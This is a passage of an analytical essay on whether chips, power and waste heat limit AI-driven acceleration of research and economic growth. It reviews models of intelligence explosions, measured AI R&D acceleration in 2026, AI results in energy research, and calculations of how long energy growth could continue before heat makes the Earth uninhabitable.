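The condition is far from certain to hold. In 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for leading AI companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

"Technically feasible" could also mean different things for power. A utility might be able to build a power line in three years but need ten because of permits. A forecast based on the three-year figure leaves out much of the shortage that companies face.

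### Whether AI researchers could make up for missing chips

Some people think AI could speed up its own development even if nobody added another chip. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Researchers call a runaway version of this a *software-only intelligence explosion*. The main objection is that ideas need testing, and the number of chips limits the number of tests.

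The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily labour can replace compute in research. If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for fixed compute, but if it is below 1, extra labour soon adds almost nothing. The table shows what happens in a standard economic formula if labour increases a thousandfold, compute stays fixed and the two start with equal weight.

| *σ* | Increase in research effort |
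|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| Close to 0 | almost none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a software-only explosion could happen. They assume that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

*A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *F* is research effort. The exponent *φ* is below 1 if each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last, and *λ* allows for duplicated work. If *σ* is above 1, research effort keeps growing as AI researchers multiply, and an explosion needs only *φ* + *λ* > 1. If *σ* is below 1, fixed compute puts a maximum on research effort, so an explosion needs *φ* > 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

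With *φ* at 0.3 and *λ* at 0.8, for instance, the outcome depends entirely on *σ*. AI progress would keep accelerating if labour could replace compute and gradually slow if it could not.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used far more compute per employee. This implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes, with a *σ* of 2.58.

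The second model uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute. As the largest AI models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute, so each experiment gets more expensive even though calculations get cheaper. The estimate of *σ* in this version is −0.10. *σ* cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

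The data are not good enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues later assumed, following another estimate for OpenAI, that training took only a tenth of the compute used for research and training combined. A constant error in this ratio would not matter, but if the ratio changed over time, the second model could be badly wrong.

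The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If tests on small models reliably predict what will work on large ones, a fixed stock of chips can support a lot of research. The transformer is a reason to doubt that they do, because its advantage grows with compute, so researchers could have underrated it in small tests.

Human labour could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, better AI reduces the number of these human-only tasks, but human labour limits the pace of research until none remain. The model omits compute shortages by design, so it cannot show that AI progress would speed up with a fixed supply of chips.

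Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to speed up without more compute or researchers, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reported gains among AI engineers, they roughly estimate the increase at 9%. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the required four times. They add that the gain per point has been rising and could soon cross the threshold, although compute shortages could weaken it.

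### The physical-headroom model

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) distinguishes the AI capability that software research makes possible from the capability that available hardware can run. It defines *physical headroom* as the available computing capacity divided by the capacity AGI needs, measured when software research reaches AGI. A headroom of 8 means there is eight times as much capacity as AGI needs. If headroom is below 1, the software is ready before there is enough hardware to run it.

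In his illustration, going from AGI to superintelligence takes 100 times as much compute, and capacity grows by about 28% a year. Software research alone would take 11.8 years to achieve that. The delays below follow from his formula.

| Headroom at AGI | Delay to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 11.8 |
| 2 | none | 15.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 18.4 |

Faster software research would make hardware a tighter limit. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software advances from AGI to superintelligence in less than half a year, but even with a headroom of 8, capacity would take about ten years to catch up at the same growth rate.

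The results depend heavily on that rate. If power stayed flat but chips improved by 40% a year, capacity would grow faster than the 28% that Burtsev assumes, and the delay in the middle row would disappear. He chose all these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and does not present them as a forecast.

His model also assumes that a hardware shortage stops people from running better AI but doesn't slow the research that produces it, which conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's second model. Burtsev accepts that compute could affect research too, and says that these scenarios isolate one of its roles. If experiments depend on chips, his delays are too short.

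### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

A *paradigm* in AI is a basic approach, such as training large neural networks on huge amounts of data. People who say that AI needs a new paradigm may mean that present methods could never produce AGI, however much compute they had. Or they may be making a claim about resources, that the necessary compute will never be available.

Genewein and colleagues think that present methods could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand. They think it may be equally likely that these methods will reach their natural limits by then. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: further scaling, a change of paradigm, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves itself. More than one could happen at once, so the other routes would remain possible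 if scaling ended.

In Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit of its current paradigm, and a breakthrough raises that limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and AI is at 0.5. A breakthrough that raises the limit to 1.5 doubles the remaining distance and, in his formula, halves the rate at which further progress gets harder. Self-improvement that had been slowing could then speed up again. A society whose power is no longer growing might therefore see long slow periods separated by bursts of progress.

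Todd gives recent evidence that new approaches can arrive quickly. In 2024 many people thought progress from larger language models was slowing, just as companies began to get large gains from reasoning models. He says a new driver of progress has appeared every couple of years. But reasoning models were an addition to language models, and companies had plenty of compute to develop them, so their success is not evidence that researchers could find a completely different method while compute was scarce.

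A new method might not relieve the power shortage, either. It could need as little power as the human brain, or it could use more electricity than earlier methods, as reasoning models did.

### Measured progress in 2026

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and communication. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both well above the 2.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI's lead-time forecast started from.

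Computing growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

AI itself seems to be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express, it found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further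 progress.

This is evidence against the strictest version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which research labour doesn't matter. It doesn't refute the model, because faster growth in experimental compute could also have contributed. It also doesn't show that AI progress could speed up on a fixed stock of chips, since Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly throughout.

Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured gain of 1.9. Part of the difference is because the newest models have had little time to affect results, and people may also overestimate how much AI helps them. But a shortage of experiments would also produce such a gap, because researchers would finish their own tasks much faster and then wait for chips.

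Outsiders cannot check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included.

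High scores also do not guarantee that a model can do a job. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own work in November, none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

### How a slowdown would appear in the data

A slowdown would probably show up first in orders for chips, then in the capacity of working data centres, and only later in AI performance. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, time horizons would double every eight months instead of every four, and so grow 2.8-fold in a year instead of eightfold. Even this large difference could be hard to detect in the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI abilities are getting harder to measure.

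Growth in training compute could also slow without any shortage. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that developers gain nothing by letting them exceed about nine months. Sevilla's research put that limit at 14 or 15 months. On current trends, the longest runs will reach nine months around 2027. Annual growth in training compute would then fall from fourfold to a little under threefold, unless other changes, such as using more chips, made up the difference.

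Several causes of a slowdown would produce similar charts of AI performance, but other data could tell them apart.

| Cause | What else would happen |
|---|---|
| Too little power | Chips wait in storage, and their prices fall |
| Too few chips | Chip prices rise, and data centres with power stand partly empty |
| Too little money | Orders for both chips and power equipment fall |
| A voluntary pause | Computing capacity keeps growing, but companies delay training or releases |
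| Benchmarks that have become too easy | Scores level off near the maximum, but harder tests still show progress |

If compute growth slowed, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would show how much algorithmic progress depends on more compute. Existing measurements cannot settle this, because compute grew quickly throughout the period they cover.

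## Whether AI could supply the next invention, and how long growth could then last

Premise 4 assumes that people still have to find the next key invention. Some technologists think AI is already that invention. AI uses a lot of electricity and generates none, so it does not remove an energy limit the way coal-fired steam power did. It is closer to what the economist Zvi Griliches, writing about hybrid corn in 1957, called "the invention of a method of inventing". If AI can do research, it could offset falling research productivity and shorten the wait for fusion, better batteries or something nobody has thought of yet.

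In the earlier model with an uncertain invention date, a society with a 3% chance of the invention each year has a 22% chance of still waiting after 50 years. If AI tripled the yearly chance to 9%, that risk would fall to about 1%. But AI may speed up only some of the steps. If a new energy source takes ten years of research, then twenty years of testing, licensing and construction, making the research ten times as fast shortens the total from 30 years to 21.

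### Thiel and the laboratories

The investor Peter Thiel has argued for years that technology outside computing has barely advanced since about 1970. In a June 2025 interview with the New York Times, he said that there would be almost total stagnation without AI. He compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps 1% a year to economic growth for 10 or 15 years, and he doubted that a lack of intelligence was holding society back. He therefore sees AI as the only candidate for the next key invention, but thinks it may not be enough to end the stagnation.

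The heads of AI companies are more confident. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman called intelligence and energy the two long-standing limits on human progress and predicted that both would become abundant in the 2030s. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long described its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Amodei also listed things that more intelligence would not speed up much, such as experiments that have to run for a certain time.

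Some of this confidence comes from the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the loop can sustain itself if doubling the research effort on algorithms at least doubles their quality. Energy research has no such loop of its own, because a better battery does not create more battery researchers. For AI to speed up energy research, it would have to improve first and then be useful in laboratories and power stations.

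### Results in energy research

AI has produced results on one part of the fusion problem, controlling the plasma. A tokamak, the most common type of fusion reactor, holds its plasma in place with magnets that need constant adjustment. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a neural network trained in a simulator had controlled 19 magnetic coils in a real tokamak, adjusting them 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues, also in *Nature*, described a system that predicted a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted an American tokamak to avoid it.

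These experiments solved control problems on existing machines. They did not raise the record plasma gain, make tritium or produce a reactor wall that can survive years of neutron bombardment. DeepMind announced in October 2025 that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on operating its SPARC reactor, but the reactor has not run, so the partnership is not yet evidence either way.

The claims about materials are larger and have held up less well. In 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind predicted 2.2 million crystal structures and judged about 380,000 of them to be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of these. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and also useful. The same year, researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new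 compounds in 17 days, but critics who examined the data concluded that none of them was new.

The best-known evidence that AI makes materials scientists more productive is no longer credible. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that researchers at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they got an AI tool. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

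Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did get from a prediction to a working sample. They screened 32 million candidate battery materials by computer, narrowed them to 18 and made one that replaces some of the lithium with sodium. The screening took days, but the laboratory work took months, and a battery company would then need years to learn whether the material lasts and how to make it cheaply. As in the 30-year example above, most of the time would go to the work after the screening.

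AI is already useful in running power grids, but the gains are modest. DeepMind's weather model GenCast, described in *Nature* in 2024, beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of the measures tested. Better forecasts help grid operators plan for wind and sunshine. The IEA estimated in 2025 that sensors and AI could free up to 175 GW of capacity on existing power lines. Estimates like this don't always lead to real gains. Hassabis suggested in 2017 that AI could save a tenth of Britain's energy use, but DeepMind's talks with the grid operator ended without a project. Google and PJM announced in 2025 that they would use AI to speed up grid connections. If it works, this would help with one of the worst delays facing data centres.

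So far, AI has helped researchers with energy technologies that people had already invented, and none of the results compares with the Haber–Bosch process. This work could still lead to a cheaper fusion reactor, and AI has improved so quickly that results from 2022 to 2025 are a weak guide to what it can do in 2035.

### What is essential and hard to improve

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* why the economy might still grow slowly even if AI becomes an excellent inventor. They build on William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Spending shifts to whatever has not become cheaper, and growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

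An account of this work from IESE Business School adds that companies can automate many jobs without reducing workers' share of income. The tasks that only people can do become relatively more expensive, which makes up for the tasks that machines have taken over. The same argument could apply to energy in place of human labour.

A simple formula shows the size of the effect. Let *A* be what AI contributes to production and *E* the supply of energy, with both starting at 1, and let

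output = 1 ÷ (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*E*).

If AI becomes ten times as productive and energy stays fixed, output is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.82. As *A* rises without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches 2, double its starting level. The elasticity of substitution, used earlier for research, is 0.5 here.

The 0.5 in front of *E* is the share of spending that initially goes to energy. This is much too high for a modern economy, so the last column of the table uses 10%.

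| AI's contribution (*A*) | Output if energy starts at 50% of spending | Output if energy starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.26 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 9.17 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 |

A fixed energy supply would therefore still allow up to tenfold growth in the second case. As the economy approached that limit, energy's share of spending would rise from a tenth to almost all of it. Depletion lowers the limit in proportion. If the energy supply fell by half, unlimited AI would raise output fivefold in the second case but only return it to its starting level in the first.

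Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such bottlenecks "weak links". His example is that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. He still thinks it quite possible that AI will push American growth above 2% a year, where it has stayed for 150 years. He expects the weak links to slow the acceleration rather than prevent it.

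The formula leaves out two ways around the limit. AI could improve energy efficiency, which has the same effect as a larger *E*. It could also build more power stations.

### Robots that build power stations

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, describe the second possibility in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first, AI directs human workers. Later, robots run factories that make more robots, as well as the mines and power plants those factories need. Eventually, much smaller machines take over this work. If robots can do all physical work, industry, including energy production, can grow as fast as its machines can copy themselves.

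Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has tried to calculate how fast an automated economy could grow. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder replaced every worker with robots and computers, kept technology otherwise unchanged, and looked for the mix of industries that could reproduce itself fastest. A robot that costs $30,000 to make and does $260,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks, so the need for labour would hardly slow growth. The economy could double in about a year if it reinvested all its output, or in about two years if people consumed a moderate share.

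Resource depletion slows this growth less than one might expect. Binder estimates that over several doublings, miners would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc, which would lower a growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building the machines and structures for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves, so the robots would have to switch to electricity.

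That switch is where energy becomes the weak link. The earlier formula for a growing solar fleet says that expansion uses a share *g* × *T* of its output, where *g* is the growth rate and *T* the energy payback time. The share cannot exceed 1, so

*g* ≤ 1 ÷ *T*.

*The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates that an automated economy could double in about seven months on today's mix of fuels, or about 17 months on solar power. Solar is slower because a power sector built from present-day panels takes 1.6 years to generate as much energy as goes into it. Even if energy were free, the economy running on today's mix could double only every five and a half months, because the supply of machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

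Binder also designed a solar power system for speed instead of durability. Panels now take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because they have to survive decades of weather. Panels that only need to last a year can be far thinner. A system of these panels, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, and the whole solar industry, including its factories, could double in a little over two weeks. Supplying 18 TW would take about 16 million tonnes of copper, less than is mined in a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 TW, though seawater contains much more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

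These calculations estimate what physics and bookkeeping permit. The fastest design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and all the results assume that AI and robots can do every job. The tables do not include local ballots, permits or grid queues, which now hold up data centres. A commenter on the first part suspected that the most advanced chips would be the real bottleneck because their supply chain is so complex. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small part of the equipment needed, but acknowledged that one of the broader industry categories could hide a bottleneck.

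AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a shorter version of Binder's case. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum liked the analysis but thought it contained very little about how likely such an explosion is. That is a fair assessment, since the analysis answers the claim that energy makes fast growth impossible, but its forecast still depends on whether full automation happens.

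Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a similar position in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which examines a dozen arguments for and against growth roughly ten times as fast as today's. They complain that people who appeal to physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. In the two-input formula, if energy starts at 10% of spending and its supply never grows, output can still approach ten times its present level. Tenfold growth at 30% a year would take about nine years, so a real bottleneck can be compatible with a period of very fast growth.

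Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One reason they aren't more confident is that the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### Time to a limit

The physical limits that Erdil and Besiroglu ask about are easy to put into numbers. If energy use starts at *D*₀ and grows at a constant rate *r*, it reaches a limit *L* when

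*D*₀ × e^(*rt*) = *L*,

which gives

*t* = ln(*L*/*D*₀) ÷ *r* = *k* ÷ *r*.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) applies this formula to a series of ever larger limits. The number *k* measures how far away a limit is, and because it is a logarithm, it is small even for enormous limits. Making a limit ten times as high adds 2.3 to *k*, which allows 230 more years of growth at 1% but only 15 more at 15%.

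For a stock of fuel, the limit applies to total use, not to use in a single year. Adding up all use until time *t* gives (*D*₀/*r*) × (e^(*rt*) − 1), and setting this equal to the stock *R* gives the same result with

*k* = ln(*rR*/*D*₀ + 1).

Nachtrieb and Smith start from world energy production of 633 exajoules a year. The table gives the results of their formula.

| Limit | Years at 1% growth | Years at 15% growth |
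|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all sunlight that reaches the Earth | 910 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C | 1,000 | 67 |
| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 1,930 | 147 |
| Demand equals the Sun's entire output | 3,060 | 204 |
| Growth would require expanding faster than light | 4,360 | 237 |

Deuterium that would last billions of years at today's rate of use would run out in less than 150 years at 15% growth. Waste heat would become a limit sooner, boiling the oceans about 80 years before the deuterium ran out. A successful fusion industry would solve fuel depletion but bring the waste heat limit closer.

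### Boiling water in 67 years

All energy use ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If people release extra heat from fusion, fission or fossil fuels, the surface warms until outgoing radiation balances the total again. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how much extra heat would raise the surface to 100°C and find a *k* of about 10. Dividing by 0.15 gives 67 years.

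The 15% is the recent growth rate of electricity use in data centres, but the 633 exajoules include every car, furnace and power station in the world. World energy use grew by an average of 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. Data centres used only 415 TWh in 2024, or about 1.5 exajoules. Starting from there raises *k* to 16, and

16 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 107 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith simulate the two kinds of demand separately, with AI's energy use growing by 15% a year and all other use by 2%. In their simulation, the deuterium lasts until about 2200. The simulation does not include temperature, so it continues for decades past the point when the same growth would have boiled the oceans.

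Their temperature calculation also needs a correction, in the other direction. Their equations imply a starting temperature of 255 kelvin (−18°C), which would be the Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect. The actual average is about 288 kelvin (15°C), so less extra heat is needed to reach boiling point, and the two results fall from 67 to 62 years and from 107 to 102. The change is small because the time depends on the logarithm of the heat required. The growth rate matters far more, and at 5% a year, data centres would take about 300 years to boil the oceans.

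No industry has grown by 15% a year for a century, and Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons why AI might not either. Rising electricity prices could make AI less profitable, chips could become more efficient, and developers could run out of training data. Nachtrieb and Smith examine what would happen if growth continued, without predicting whether it will.

The paper describes collecting solar energy in space as the obvious next step. Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from this, though the affiliation does not affect the algebra. By the paper's own formula, expanding into space would not sustain 15% growth for long, because the economy would go from the waste-heat limit to using the Sun's entire output in another 137 years.

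### Harm before boiling

Heat would make the Earth unliveable long before the oceans boiled. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses two lower thresholds. According to an earlier modelling study cited in the paper, warming of about 6°C might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. Warming of about 42°C could produce a *moist greenhouse*, in which so much water vapour rises into the upper atmosphere that the planet gradually loses its oceans.

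They estimate the warming from the balance between sunlight and radiation. If *T* is the present temperature in kelvin, *Q* the waste heat per square metre and *S* the sunlight the Earth absorbs per square metre (about 238 watts), then

warming = *T* × ((1 + *Q*/*S*)^(1/4) − 1).

Human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the planet. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. The next table combines this formula with the two starting points from the last section.

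| Warming from waste heat alone | Heat needed (watts per square metre) | All energy use at 2% growth | All energy use at 15% | Data centres at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 3.3 | 222 years | 30 years | 70 years |
| 6°C | 20 | 313 years | 42 years | 82 years |
| 42°C | 172 | 419 years | 56 years | 96 years |
| 85°C (boiling) | 431 | 465 years | 62 years | 102 years |

The 6°C threshold comes about 150 years before boiling at 2% growth, which is close to the historical rate, and 20 years before at 15%. Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth of around 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years. They think their temperature estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, because the formula holds the atmosphere constant and so leaves out any further greenhouse effect.

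Solar power causes less warming because most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the ground or air anyway. Only the part that would otherwise have been reflected into space adds heat, and the Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight. A perfectly black panel that turns 20% of sunlight into electricity absorbs five units of sunlight for each unit of electricity, and 1.5 of those five would have been reflected. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity releases three units of heat for each unit of electricity. On these figures, solar power allows twice as much electricity for the same warming, which delays the limit by about 35 years at 2% growth. Wind and hydroelectric power may add no direct heat, but there isn't enough of either to support centuries of growth.

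Balbi and Lingam describe three possible futures for a civilisation in this position. It can keep growing until it destroys itself, it can stop increasing its energy use, or it can move its heaviest energy use into space, where the heat does no harm. They also mention sunshades, which would cool the planet by blocking some sunlight but leave less of it for solar panels. The second future resembles Wong and Bartlett's homeostatic awakening, except that heat forces growth in energy use to stop even if every invention arrives on time, whereas in the city model the reason for stopping is that inventions come too slowly.

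### Naudé's 26 years

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, makes a similar calculation for the world economy, using an argument from the physicist Tom Murphy. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year from 18 TW, waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100°C in about 414 years. The result agrees closely with the table above, which uses slightly slower growth.

Naudé then asks what would happen if a superintelligent AI raised economic growth to 35% a year, and arrives at about 26 years from its invention to boiling oceans. The figure contains an arithmetic mistake. He assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as the economy, which makes 31.5%, but then divides by 35%. The correct division is

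9.41 ÷ 0.315 ≈ 30 years,

and 30 is the figure in his introduction, although the abstract has 26.

The factor of 0.9 is a weaker part of the calculation than the division. Naudé calls it a correlation, which measures how closely two things move together, not how much one changes when the other does. World output has grown faster than energy use for decades. If energy use grew half as fast as the economy, the 30 years would become 54. An economy that grew by 35% a year for 30 years would be about 8,000 times as large as today's. People or machines would presumably detect the warming well before the 30 years were up and have enormous resources to deal with it.

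Naudé expects the Earth to become too hot for people long before it reaches the technical limit, and he calls it "heroic" to assume that clean growth will continue for very long. He argues more broadly that the Industrial Revolution began the final phase of human history. The heat calculation supports the narrower conclusion that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing exponentially for many more centuries.

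### Centuries and decades

That narrower conclusion holds whatever energy source people invent. At 2% growth, either fusion or a source unknown to physics today would warm the planet by 6°C in roughly 300 years. Economic growth could continue after energy use levelled off, but only if people kept getting more value from each unit of energy. In the two-input formula, a fixed *E* eventually stops growth unless efficiency improves, and computing efficiency also has limits.

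Waste heat sets a limit on energy use that no amount of spending can raise, except by moving the energy use off the planet or shading the Earth. That limit is far above present energy use. Data centres could use about 35,000 times as much electricity as they did in 2024 before their heat alone warmed the Earth by 1°C. If their use grew by 15% a year from 485 TWh in 2025, it would reach about 1,960 TWh in 2035 and release about 0.0004 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly one six-thousandth of the present warming effect of greenhouse gases. The carbon dioxide from any gas plants that powered the data centres would affect the climate far more than their heat.

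The solar ceiling is also far above the limits that matter in the next decade. Binder estimates that covering all land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 TW, more than 300 times present energy use. But companies that want more power in 2030 are waiting for turbines, transformers and permits. A formula that contains only a limit, a starting point and a growth rate omits these constraints.
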